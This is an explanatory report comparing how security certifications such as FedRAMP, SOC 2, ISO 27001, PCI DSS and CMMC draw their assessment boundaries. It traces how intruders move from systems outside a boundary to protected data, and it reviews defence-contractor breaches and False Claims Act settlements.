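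Schneider Downs says the description must state what a carved-out supplier does and which types of control the company expects it to have. The reader needs the supplier's own report to learn whether those controls exist. Schellman advises companies that use a carve-out to check the supplier's report for a clean opinion from the accountant, any exceptions, and any controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. A customer reading a SOC 2 report should ask the company whether it has made these checks.

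The full report normally goes only to customers and others who know enough about the service to understand it, often under a confidentiality agreement. A company can also commission a SOC 3 report, which AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* classes as a general-use report, meaning anyone may read it. A SOC 3 report is less detailed and does not list the accountant's individual tests.

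A company that wants to make a claim about its whole organisation can use another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity. The description in a SOC 2 report covers a service organisation's system, whereas the description in a SOC for Cybersecurity report covers an organisation's programme for managing cybersecurity risk (Blanco-Best, 2022, a written statement published by the US Department of Labor in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*). Companies advertise SOC 2 far more often, probably because customers ask for it by name.

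### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. An accredited certification firm checks that the organisation operates such a system, issues a three-year certificate, and usually returns for smaller audits during that period. The firm examines technical controls as evidence that the system works, but does not certify that every machine is secure.

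Under clause 4.3 of the standard, the organisation decides the boundaries of its management system and must write them down. It has to consider its circumstances, the requirements of customers and regulators, and the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of others. The clause sets no minimum scope, so a company with twenty offices can certify one office, or one department in that office.

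The certification firm can refuse a scope that makes no sense. A company that certifies its data centre, for example, cannot ignore the separate team that administers the servers. If the certified part shares computers or staff with the rest of the company, the company has to include that dependency in its risk assessment. But it can deal with the risk through, for example, an internal service agreement, and the certification firm does not have to audit the other department in full.

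The scope statement shows where the management system applies, and a separate document, the statement of applicability, shows which controls the organisation uses there. In the second document, the organisation must record which controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it has left out any of the 93 controls in Annex A of the standard's 2022 edition. A company that writes no software, for example, could reasonably leave out the control on secure coding. If the scope covers only one small office, even a long list of controls applies only to that office.

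Outsiders can usually read the certificate, which gives the organisation's name, the scope in a sentence or two, and the sites. Under the international rules for certification firms, anyone can ask the issuing firm to confirm a certificate's status and scope. Companies publish the statement of applicability less often, and they hardly ever publish the risk assessment, where they would describe their dependence on systems outside the scope.

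### PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data, and to those that could affect its security. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card brands, publishes the standard, and banks and card brands enforce it mainly through contracts with shops and payment companies. Large merchants generally need a yearly assessment, while many smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

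Under PCI DSS, the business proposes the scope, but it has less freedom than under the other schemes. The cardholder data environment consists of the people, processes and systems that handle card data, plus any system with an unrestricted connection to them, even if it never handles a card number. The scope also covers systems that have a restricted connection to this environment or could affect its security. *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) includes identity systems, log servers and computers that reach the environment indirectly through another machine.

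A business can leave a system out of scope only by separating it so well that an intruder who took complete control of it could not affect the security of the card environment. CMMC's scoping rule, by contrast, does not assume that the system has been compromised.

Separating card systems from the rest of the network is optional, but a business that doesn't do so must treat its whole network as in scope. A business that relies on separation must hire or assign a qualified tester to try to break through it at least once a year. The business must also confirm its scope every year. Businesses that provide services to other businesses must do both every six months. If a business needs an outside assessment, an assessor checks the result.

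Not every requirement applies to every system in scope, and an assessor can test a sample of similar machines. There is no equivalent of CMMC's risk managed assets.

The public can read little of a payment-card assessment. A business's main proof is an attestation of compliance, a signed summary that it gives to its bank or its customers. A service provider's form has spaces to list the services the assessment covered and those it did not, which is very useful to customers who ask for the attestation instead of accepting a logo on a website.

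### The four schemes compared

| | FedRAMP (minimum-scope rule) | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the scope | The cloud provider | The company's management | The organisation | The merchant or service provider |
| What limits the choice | It must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security | The description must be fair and consistent with commitments to customers | The organisation must consider its dependencies and obligations, but there is no minimum size | It must include everything that handles card data or could affect its security |
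| Connected systems | In scope if likely to affect the data | In scope if part of the described system | A risk for the organisation to assess | In scope unless an intruder who controlled them could not affect card security |
| Suppliers | The provider documents each relevant supplier and the measures against its risks | Management includes or carves out their controls | The organisation manages them as a risk | The business must track which requirements each supplier meets |
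| What an outsider can read | A public list of covered services and, increasingly, of suppliers | Usually only a SOC 3 report, if there is one | Usually the certificate, with its short scope statement | Usually little, although customers can ask for the attestation |

### Reading a scope statement

Larkfield Software, an invented company, sells payroll and expenses software. Its website displays a security certificate badge. A customer who asks for the certificate receives this statement: "The development, operation and support of Larkfield Payroll by Larkfield Software Ltd at its Leeds office, excluding hosting services provided by third parties."

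The customer should first check that the statement names the product it wants to buy. The statement does not cover Larkfield Expenses, and it covers the mobile app only if the company treats the app as part of Larkfield Payroll. A customer who buys both products should assume that only Larkfield Payroll is covered until the company shows otherwise.

The next thing to check is the legal entity. The certificate may name Larkfield Software Ltd, the British company, while the customer's contract is with Larkfield Software Inc. in the United States. If the two use the same computers and staff, the difference hardly matters. But if the American company bought a competitor last year and still runs that competitor's old servers, the certificate probably doesn't cover them.

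The statement also names only the Leeds office. Suppose Larkfield's privacy notice mentions a support team in Manila. If those employees can open customers' payroll records, part of the support that the certificate appears to cover takes place at a site the assessor may not have examined. The same may be true of support provided by employees who work from home.

The last words leave out hosting, meaning the servers that store the payroll records. This may be reasonable if a large cloud company runs the servers and has its own certificate. The customer should ask who the supplier is and check that its certificate covers the service and region Larkfield uses. The customer should also ask who configures the servers. This is normally Larkfield's job, so the supplier's certificate would not cover configuration mistakes.

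The scope statement neither includes nor excludes some important systems, such as Larkfield's email, its identity system and the computers on which its developers write code. The customer could ask, "If someone took control of your identity system, could they reach our payroll records, and did the assessor examine that system?" Larkfield might have a good answer, because the assessor may well have looked at the identity system when examining how the product is operated. A short scope statement isn't evidence that the company hid something, but it doesn't answer the customer's question.

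### The hardest scope to narrow

PCI DSS's scope is the hardest of the four to narrow, because the business must assume that an intruder already controls a system when deciding whether it is in scope. FedRAMP's rule has similar wording, but it depends on whether a system is *likely* to affect the data, and the provider makes the first judgement. ISO/IEC 27001 is probably the easiest to narrow, because a company can choose a small part of itself. SOC 2 is probably the next easiest, because a company can choose one product, though it must describe it fairly.

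Suppose the controlled drawings at the pump manufacturer from the CMMC example were card numbers. PCI DSS would cover the 63 items that were in scope under CMMC, plus the 40 engineers' laptops, because they reach the card data through the remote desktops. The total would be 103 of the company's 254 items, or about two fifths.

The 150 office computers also share login servers with the protected systems, so the company could keep them out of scope only if it could show that an intruder on an office computer could not get through those servers to the card data. If it couldn't, the scope would rise to 253 items, which is everything except the email service, and email might be included too if employees used it to reset their passwords. The company would probably buy separate login servers for the protected systems, which would also remove a route for intruders.

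The company would have to maintain security updates, logs and access rules on many more machines, and pay for yearly tests of its separation. A small business may not be able to afford this, and the work on low-risk computers would take time away from protecting the servers that hold the data.

Many merchants avoid most of these costs by never handling card numbers. An online shop can send customers to a payment company's page to enter their card details, and a physical shop can use terminals that encrypt the number before it reaches the shop's network. This is easy for shops because they need the payment, not the card number. A defence contractor needs the drawings to make brackets, so it has to keep the data and find another way to limit the cost of protecting it.

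## How can a system outside the boundary lead an intruder inside?

An intruder who wants a manufacturer's drawings can start on an office laptop or a forgotten test machine and work towards the server that stores the drawings. Security professionals call this lateral movement. According to *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, it is one of the most common techniques intruders use after getting into a network.

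CMMC's separation rule limits where controlled data can go. In lateral movement, an intruder moves from the unprotected systems towards that data. A stolen password contains none of that data, but it may be enough to let an intruder into the enclave where the data is kept.

### Points and arrows

One way to look for these routes is to draw the company's systems as points and the access between them as arrows. An arrow runs from one system to another if controlling the first could let someone log in to the second, change it, or read its data.

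An arrow differs from a network connection. The pump manufacturer's office computers exchange data with its login servers, but an intruder on one of those computers still needs a password or an exploitable flaw to get into the servers. A password in an old email creates an arrow from the mailbox to whatever the password opens, even if no cable or firewall rule links the two.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST SP 800-207) uses a similar model. A person, program or device asks for access to a resource, and an enforcement point between them allows or refuses the request. Everything behind the enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone", where the system treats everyone as having passed the last check. The paper's example is an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mill about near the gates. The checkpoint can't stop anyone already past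 it, so the paper recommends making the zone as small as possible and moving the checks closer to each resource. In these terms, an arrow is a request that the enforcement point would allow.

When a company draws its assessment boundary around data, seven kinds of connection commonly remain between systems outside the boundary and systems inside it, and intruders have used similar connections in breaches of cloud and software companies.

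### A shared identity system

Most companies prefer to run one identity system, so that each employee has one account and the company can close it when the employee leaves. The servers in the enclave rely on that system to identify who is logging in. An intruder who controls the identity system can therefore log in to the enclave as an engineer without having to bypass the enclave's own access rules.

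Zero trust does not remove this problem. Rose and colleagues describe the components that decide on access as the key ones in the enterprise, and warn that a compromised one could approve requests it should refuse. They recommend logging and auditing every change to these components.

As at the pump manufacturer, a CMMC assessor tests the login servers but not the office systems that use them. If the enclave has its own identity system, it no longer shares login servers with the office, but engineers then need two accounts and somebody has to maintain both systems. Requiring an extra proof of identity at the enclave takes less work, but it works only if the corporate identity system cannot replace that proof. If an office administrator can register a new token for any employee, an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can too.

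### Administrators who work on both sides

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Network security fundamentals* explains that administrators' accounts are prime targets because they can typically change security settings, install software and open every file on a computer. If an administrator looks after both the office network and the enclave, an intruder who takes over their account in one may therefore be able to reach the other.

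The risk is greatest when the administrator uses an ordinary office computer. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* uses the term "browsing up" for managing a system from a device that is less trustworthy than the system itself. NCSC counts any device used to browse the web or open outside email as untrusted. Some companies make administrators connect through an intermediate machine, known as a jump box. This helps a company monitor what administrators do, but it does not make their laptops trustworthy. Malicious software on a laptop can take over the session after the administrator has logged in, even if logging in required two proofs of identity.

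NCSC recommends the reverse arrangement, "browsing down". The administrator works on a clean machine and opens outside email and web pages only in a separate virtual machine or on a remote computer. If an email turns out to be malicious, the intruder is stuck in that less trusted environment.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions sorts administrators into four tiers by how much damage an intruder could do with their access. Its *Privileged users security policy* requires dedicated workstations only for the top two tiers, which cover control of the entire organisation and of critical data and services. Staff who reset passwords are in the lowest tier, where the department expects an intruder's impact to be limited. But the impact depends on whose passwords they can reset. If they can reset those of engineers with access to the enclave, an intruder could reach the drawings through the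 support desk.

A CMMC assessor should examine the workstations that administrators use to manage the enclave, but will not examine a personal laptop that an administrator once used for an urgent repair unless it appears in the logs. The assessor can still test whether the enclave accepts administrators' connections from devices other than these workstations, because the enclave's own servers control which devices administrators can connect from.

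NCSC also warns about the network that administrators use to manage equipment. A company may put several layers of protection between its office and its file server, then connect the management ports of all the equipment to a single switch. An intruder who reaches that switch can bypass those layers. The remedy is to build similar layers into the management network, with different passwords for each layer.

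### Test systems with live permissions

Programmers test new software away from the live system, usually with made-up data. But a test program sometimes keeps an account on the live system, perhaps because a programmer needed one for an afternoon. The test server holds nothing sensitive, so a boundary drawn around sensitive data leaves it out, and the company probably maintains it less carefully than the live system.

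Programs often log in with only an API key, which is a long secret string. Rose and colleagues point out that a software agent may face weaker login checks than a person doing the same work, so an intruder who copies the agent's key could impersonate it.

In principle, CMMC covers this case. A test server that can access the file server is not separate from it, so the test server should be classified as at least a risk managed asset. Even then, the assessor would normally only read about the test server in the security plan, which will not mention the permission if the contractor has forgotten it. It is better to check the file server, where the assessor can go through the list of accounts and ask what each one is for.

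The control is to give the test environment its own accounts, with no rights in the live one. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quotes a 2022 White House memorandum that requires US federal agencies to "meaningfully isolate environments" so that an intruder in one application cannot easily move to others. CISA advises organisations to identify the resources they want to isolate, then find everything that depends on them before writing the rules. A list of these dependencies would show many of the connections between a resource and other systems, including some that people had forgotten.

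### Passwords and diagnostic files that drift out

Employees often copy secrets into ordinary business systems. A manager emails a new colleague a password, or an engineer with a broken program attaches a diagnostic file to a support ticket without noticing that it contains the program's login key. Anyone who can read the mailbox or the ticket can use the secret.

Rose and colleagues warn that network diagrams, configuration files and stored monitoring data can also help an intruder choose what to attack next. The tool that holds a company's access rules is especially informative because it shows which accounts can open the most valuable data.

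The assessor checks how the enclave stores its own passwords and logs. Under Department of Defense guidance, this includes old logs that the contractor has moved offline or into cloud storage. But nobody searches the office mailboxes for copies. CMMC's definition of security protection data arguably does not cover those copies, for the same reason that it does not seem to cover a password typed on an engineer's laptop.

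A company can scan its email and chat for anything that looks like a key, which will catch some of the copies. Making the copies useless is more reliable. If a login also requires a physical token, a password found in an email is not enough to get in, and a key that expires after an hour won't work for someone who finds it in last year's tickets. Staff can also remove secrets from diagnostic files before the files leave the enclave.

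### Software built outside and installed inside

The enclave runs software that somebody else wrote. If an intruder alters a program on the machine where programmers build it, the enclave's administrators will install the altered version.

The Defense Department's guide gives the example of an anti-malware tool that a central computing group installs throughout a company, including the enclave. The assessor may examine the tool, the staff who maintain it and the server that manages it, but not the vendor's offices.

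Vendors usually sign their software digitally so that customers can check that nobody has altered it since, but a signature doesn't help if an intruder altered the program before it was signed. The customer can still limit what a bad program could do. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a paper from a defence industry body that shares security information, points out that remote desktop servers can by default connect to any address on the internet. It recommends blocking unnecessary connections, which would make it harder for a malicious program to send drawings out. It also advises against letting ordinary users install software.

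Documents can also bring in malicious code. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, NCSC now recommends that organisations facing targeted attacks pass incoming data through a series of steps that build confidence in the data as it moves to a more trusted system. This takes more work than a single firewall check, and NCSC intends it for organisations where a breach would have significant consequences.

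### Suppliers with standing access

The American non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. One of these, *Trusted Relationship*, is to enter through a supplier's existing connection, which may get less scrutiny than the usual ways in. The suppliers include computer support firms and companies that maintain heating systems or lifts. A lift company may need to reach only the lift controls, but those may be on the same network as everything else.

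Some suppliers have much wider access. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1199 Trusted Relationship*, which reproduces a longer version of the entry, adds that Microsoft Office 365 customers can grant administrator rights over their accounts to a reseller. An intruder who takes over the reseller's account may then control the customer's email and files without attacking the customer.

If a supplier hosts a CMMC enclave, how much of its infrastructure is in scope depends on how well it isolates the enclave from its other systems, according to DoD slides for contractors. Even when a supplier's service is in scope, the assessor does not examine the supplier's other customers, and an intruder might get in through one of them. NCSC therefore advises companies to ask how the supplier prevents this.

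NCSC gives the example of a specialist device whose vendor needs remote access to support it. The vendor should be able to reach only that device, and the customer's equipment should enforce the limit. If the customer just trusts the vendor's staff not to look around, a break-in at the vendor will do far more damage. NCSC also recommends separate access systems for different suppliers, and suggests turning access on only while someone is working on a support request.

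Monitoring can catch some of what remains. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect abuse of Trusted Relationships (third-party and delegated admin access)* (2025) suggests looking for a supplier's login followed by access that is unusual for that account, and then movement to other systems from the same session. The customer needs a reasonable idea of what the supplier normally does, which is easier to form if the supplier's access is narrow.

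### A laptop that shows the drawings

When an engineer works through a remote desktop, an intruder who controls the engineer's laptop cannot copy the file server's disk, but they can see whatever the engineer sees and may be able to type commands as the engineer. ND-ISAC, which makes the case for remote desktops, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that the data "remains protected" even if someone compromises the laptop. It is more careful in its summary, where it says that remote desktops limit the consequences of a compromised laptop and that companies still need security controls on the laptop itself.

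The assessor checks the settings on the remote desktop server and ignores the laptop. CMMC already requires certain blocks for the laptop to stay out of scope, and ND-ISAC recommends blocking screen capture as well. Blocking screen capture is a weaker control because it depends partly on software on the laptop and can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

No control breaks this link completely, because the engineer has to see the drawings. A company can accept connections only from up-to-date laptops that it manages, which would keep out the least secure machines. Rose and colleagues recommend considering the state of the device and the user's usual behaviour whenever someone asks for access. They concede that an intruder with both an employee's login details and computer may still be able to open whatever the employee can. The company can reduce the loss by giving each engineer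 only the drawings for their current project and by ending idle sessions quickly.

### Eight systems and the routes between them

Suppose a small company that makes valves has a certificate covering three systems: a file server with controlled drawings, a remote desktop server and a login server. Five other systems are outside the boundary: an engineer's laptop, an administrator's laptop, the email service, a development server and a computer at its technical support firm.

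| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Remote desktop server | File server | Engineers open drawings through it |
| Login server | File server | The file server relies on it to identify users |
| Login server | Remote desktop server | The remote desktop server relies on it to identify users |
| Engineer's laptop | Remote desktop server | The engineer works through it |
| Administrator's laptop | Login server | The administrator manages accounts from it |
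| Email service | Login server | An old message contains an administrator's password |
| Development server | File server | A test program has a key that opens live drawings |
| Development server | Remote desktop server | Programmers build the drawing viewer there |
| Support firm's computer | Remote desktop server | The firm can connect at any time to maintain it |

Three of the nine arrows are inside the boundary, and six cross it. An intruder who starts outside has eight routes to the file server:

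1. Engineer's laptop → remote desktop server → file server
2. Support firm's computer → remote desktop server → file server
3. Administrator's laptop → login server → file server
4. Administrator's laptop → login server → remote desktop server → file server
5. Email service → login server → file server
6. Email service → login server → remote desktop server → file server
7. Development server → file server
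8. Development server → remote desktop server → file server

An intruder can reach the drawings through any of the five outside systems. Seven of the eight routes pass through the login server or the remote desktop server. The assessor tests both servers, which may close some of these routes. For example, the 110 requirements include an extra proof of identity for administrators. If the login server enforces it, the password in the old email is no longer enough to log in, and routes 5 and 6 are closed even if no one examines the email service.

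A careful CMMC assessor would also object to leaving out the administrator's laptop, which manages a security protection asset, and the development server, which can open the drawings. The assessor would first have to find them, perhaps from the login server's logs and the file server's list of accounts.

Suppose the company fixes these problems by giving the administrator a dedicated workstation, canceling the test program's key, and building the drawing viewer on a separate machine. It also puts the workstation and the build machine inside the boundary, so the certificate now covers five systems instead of three. Only routes 1 and 2 remain. Route 1 exists whenever the engineer is at work, but route 2 exists for perhaps a few hours a month if the company turns on the support firm's access only for repairs.

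The build machine helps only if the programmers cannot easily put a bad change into the viewer from their own laptops. Otherwise, an intruder who controls a laptop can still reach the viewer through the build machine. The company could require a second programmer to review every change, which would force an intruder to deceive or compromise two people.

### Where the data sits and what can reach it

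At the original valve company, the drawings are stored on the file server, and engineers use them on the remote desktop server. A boundary based only on where the data is would contain those two systems. CMMC adds the login server because it protects them. A boundary based on what can reach the data would contain all eight systems.

Of the schemes compared earlier, PCI DSS comes closest to the wider boundary. But no scheme can include every system with a possible route in. The support firm has other customers, each with its own suppliers, so following every route would soon take in much of the economy. Assessors need a limit, and FedRAMP tries to set one by testing whether a system is *likely* to affect the data.

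The graph also treats every arrow as equally easy to follow, but a working key on a neglected server is much more useful to an intruder than a laptop that they can exploit only while its owner is logged in. A company with a long list of arrows should start with the easy ones that lead straight to the data, such as the test program's key.

Defending a network's edge still helps, since without a firewall around its three certified systems the valve company would have many more than six arrows to worry about. CISA therefore exaggerates somewhat when it describes this traditional approach as no longer effective. CISA itself says that dividing a network into small segments should add to other defences, not replace them. The technology for segmentation is available, as NIST and 24 outside collaborators showed by building 19 example zero trust systems. Those examples show that the parts can work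 together, but not how many intrusions the approach prevents.

Rose and colleagues expect that moving to zero trust may change an organisation's authorization boundaries, because it adds components that decide on access and relies less on the network's edge. They do not say where the new boundaries should go. To work that out from its access graph, a company would need to know the graph's arrows, and the documents it prepares for an assessor would show only some of them. For example, a network diagram would show the support firm's connection but not the password in the old email.

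## What has gone wrong at the boundary in the defence industry?

Defence contractors' boundaries fail in two ways. Sometimes an intruder breaks into ordinary corporate systems, such as email, and finds protected data there or uses those systems to reach it. In other cases the contractor keeps protected data on a system it never declared or documented, so nobody checks that system. This is a failure even if no intruder finds it. The public learns about intrusions mainly from government warnings and the press, and about undeclared systems mainly from lawsuits.

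### Intrusions through ordinary networks

In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into a US Navy contractor's computers in January and February of that year. They took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare, including plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile. The contractor kept this material on an unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that the files, taken together, could count as classified. The officials did not name the contractor, and the newspaper gave much more detail about what the hackers took than about how they got in.

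The Defense Department's deadline for contractors to meet the 110 requirements had passed only weeks earlier, on 31 December 2017. The public account doesn't show whether the contractor had missed the deadline or had met the requirements and lost the data anyway.

In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint advisory, AA22-047A, about Russian state hackers who had targeted cleared defence contractors, the companies that the government allows to handle classified information. From at least January 2020, the hackers sent deceptive emails, guessed common passwords and exploited known flaws in software that contractors had not updated. They concentrated on Microsoft 365, an email and document service, and in some cases kept their access for at least six months. They took emails and unclassified documents, some about weapons development and some containing export-controlled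 technology.

The agencies' advice in AA22-047A focused more on securing accounts, for example by requiring an extra proof of identity, than on dividing up networks. They also advised contractors to review their relationships with cloud and support suppliers. The emphasis on accounts makes sense for a campaign that targeted email, because dividing up a network does little to protect information already in a mailbox.

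In October 2022 the same agencies published AA22-277A, which describes a single intrusion. Hackers had access to an unnamed defence company's Microsoft Exchange email server by mid-January 2021. CISA, which helped the company from November 2021 to January 2022, could not determine how they first got in. The hackers used an administrator's account to access mailboxes, used Impacket, a publicly available toolkit, to move to other machines, and copied contract files from shared drives. Several groups had probably been in the network, and some access lasted about a year.

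This is close to the route at the valve company, from email through an administrator's account to the file server. If the company had kept its contract files in an enclave with separate administrators' accounts, the stolen account would probably not have opened them. AA22-277A recommended dividing networks by role and function so that an intruder in one part cannot easily move to another. Agencies give this advice to almost everyone, so it is only weak evidence that the company's network lacked such divisions.

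All three cases predate CMMC certificates, since the programme's rule took effect in December 2024. They show where intruders enter and what they find, but they are not examples of a certified enclave failing. An outsider would have trouble spotting such a failure today, because contractors report incidents to the Defense Department rather than to the public, and the department does not publish a list of certified companies to compare with news of a breach.

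### When poor security becomes a false claim

Evidence about data outside a documented boundary comes mostly from cases under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the US government liable for three times the government's losses, plus penalties. In a cybersecurity case, the contractor may have delivered good work, but the government argues that the contract also required certain security measures and that the contractor requested payment knowing it had not provided them.

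A private person who knows about a false claim can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. The government can then take over the case, as it did with the suit against Georgia Tech, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*. The department has pursued such cases under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative since October 2021.

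Four settlements since the start of 2025 bear directly on the boundary:

| Contractor | Announced | Sum | Where the boundary allegedly failed | Period of that failure | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Outside email host | January 2018 to September 2022 | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Internal development system with no security plan | 2015 to 2021 | $1,512,000 |
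| Georgia Tech | September 2025 | $875,000 | Research laboratory with no security plan | Until at least February 2020 | $201,250 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Outside cloud storage | February 2023 to October 2024 | $2.35 million |

A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and said it was glad to avoid the distraction of litigation (AJC, *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025). ILC did not admit liability either, and its parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026). Of the four, only MORSECORP admitted a list of specific facts, so its case is the best evidence of what happened inside a company.

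### Working systems that nobody had documented

Raytheon and a subsidiary used an internal development system for unclassified defence work. According to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the government alleged that they never wrote a system security plan for it and did not meet other security requirements. Raytheon allegedly used the system to develop, use or store protected information on 29 contracts and subcontracts.

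Raytheon's development system allegedly held the information that its government contracts protected, because the development was the work the government was paying for. "Development system" sounds like somewhere programmers try things out with made-up data, which a company could reasonably leave outside its boundary. An assessor who accepted the label without asking what was on the machines would have missed the protected information.

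The missing plan may also have caused trouble for the business's next owner. Raytheon's parent company, RTX, sold the business in March 2024, and it became part of Nightwing. Nightwing was a party to the settlement even though the alleged conduct had ended in 2021. A buyer normally reads the security plan to learn what it is acquiring, which it cannot do if the seller never wrote one.

Georgia Tech's case concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defence research for the Defense Department. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software until December 2021. In its 2024 complaint, the government said that Georgia Tech had approved the lab's refusal to install the software, against university policy, to satisfy the professor in charge.

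The complaint also alleged that when the lab finally wrote a plan, Georgia Tech failed to include in it all the laptops, desktops and servers that it should have covered. Of the allegations, this is the closest to a boundary that is too narrow. A reader of the plan would have had no reason to suspect that other machines existed. When the case settled, the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* repeated the allegations about the missing plan and the antivirus software but did not mention this one, so it is unclear how much weight the government still put on it.

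Some companies may not know enough about their own systems to draw a boundary. On 13 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that Johnson Controls would pay $5 million over its work on heating, cooling and related building products for four federal agencies. The government alleged that the company failed to control access to protected information because it had too little knowledge or control of its own systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The allegations covered 25 contracts and subcontracts between January 2018 and August 2025.

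ILC's whistleblower described a similar problem with contracts. He alleged that ILC Dover had no organised way to identify which ones involved controlled information, and that he did not persuade its managers to address this until late 2023. A contractor cannot draw its boundary without knowing which contracts bring in protected information, however well it secures the systems it already knows about.

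### Email and cloud storage at other companies

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had an outside company host its email. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSECORP admitted that it did not ensure that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, or that the host followed the Defense Department's rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence.

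Those rules matter if an intruder breaches a contractor's email host. The contractor can give the department's investigators access to its own servers, but if the host has not agreed to cooperate, the investigators may never learn which messages the intruder read.

The admitted facts concern the host's security and do not identify any particular message, so MORSECORP may have lost nothing. But customers, engineers and suppliers send each other documents all day, and leaving the email service off a company's network diagram is not enough to keep protected information out of its email.

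ILC's outside service was a cloud provider. ILC makes defence and aerospace equipment, and its contracts supported the US Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that ILC stored engineering, manufacturing and quality documents, including protected defence information, with the provider without checking that it met the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), the whistleblower also alleged that ILC used the standard version of Microsoft's Office 365 for email instead of GCC High, a version built for US government work, but this allegation is not in the settlement agreement.

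In both cases, the problem was that the contractor was responsible for protected data on somebody else's systems and had not established how secure those systems were. Neither case shows that the outside service was insecure, and a large cloud company may well protect files better than a small contractor could.

ILC also allegedly lacked adequate security plans for most of the period from January 2018 to October 2024. The government's allegations leave out 11 March to 31 August 2022, but Crowell & Moring warn against treating such omissions as findings that ILC complied, since the settlement agreement does not explain the dates. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) points out that an accurate plan helps to identify gaps. An adequate plan would have had to list the cloud provider that began storing ILC's documents in February 2023, but ILC allegedly had no such plan at the time.

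### Scores for systems that did not match them

Contractors file a score with the Defense Department that can range from -203 to 110, where 110 means they meet every requirement. The department uses the score to decide who is eligible for contracts, but how informative it is depends on where the assessment boundary was drawn.

Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus in December 2020. The government alleged that the university had no campus-wide computer system, and that the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold protected information. If so, an official who looked up the university would have seen a high score that applied to none of the computers used for defence research. A university whose laboratories run their own equipment has no obvious single system to score, which might explain why someone invented a model environment, but the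 department still needed to know about the real systems.

MORSECORP's score described real systems but was 246 points too high. The company reported 104 in January 2021. Until that month, it had lacked a consolidated written plan for each of its systems, so it is hard to see what a careful score could have been based on. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was -142. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until eleven months later, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

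Of ILC's two companies, ILC Astrospace allegedly posted no assessment, and ILC Dover's assessment allegedly did not follow the required method. Consultants told ILC in November 2018 that dozens of requirements were unmet, and much the same in September 2024. According to Legal 500, the government calculated that these findings would have produced scores of -59 and 21 if ILC had had the security plans needed to calculate a score. The second score is 80 points higher than the first but still 89 short of full compliance.

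Some cybersecurity settlements don't involve the boundary. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 on 1 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). The government alleged that a Honeywell business unit had failed to meet the requirements on its Grey and Gold Networks between April 2020 and December 2023. Honeywell did not admit liability, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Under The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*. Both sides knew which networks the contract's requirements applied to, so the dispute was about security inside them.

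An outside assessor would probably catch some of these failures more easily than others. A competent one would notice if a company had no security plan, because the assessment starts with the plan. They would also correct an inflated score and ask for evidence about a cloud provider listed in the plan. An undeclared development system would be harder to find, especially if the company had a well-documented enclave to show. To find it, the assessor would have to compare the enclave with the company's contracts and ask where each piece of work was done.

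### Insiders who reported the problem

Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements under the Justice Department's initiative up to early November 2026, 11 of them in cases that whistleblowers started. Most of these whistleblowers had worked at the organisation involved and had some responsibility for computing or security. They included a former director of engineering at Raytheon, two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, and ILC's former director of cybersecurity.

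Insiders are well placed to find these problems because they know where people actually keep files and can compare that with what the company told the government. A customer sees only the score, and an assessor sees what the company presents and whatever they find in a short visit.

But insiders take a risk by reporting. ILC's whistleblower said that he had raised his concerns inside the company without result, and that ILC fired him for doing so. ILC appears to have settled that complaint separately for $180,000. His share of the main settlement was $2.35 million, but he could not have counted on it when he spoke up.

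He also sued Gray Analytics, which had done work for ILC and is accredited as a CMMC assessment organisation. The government did not take up the claims against the firm, and the whistleblower's side dropped them, so there is no basis for concluding that it did anything wrong. The conduct the government described at ILC ended before the CMMC rule took effect, and the allegations against ILC do not concern a CMMC certificate.

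### No count of the enclaves that held

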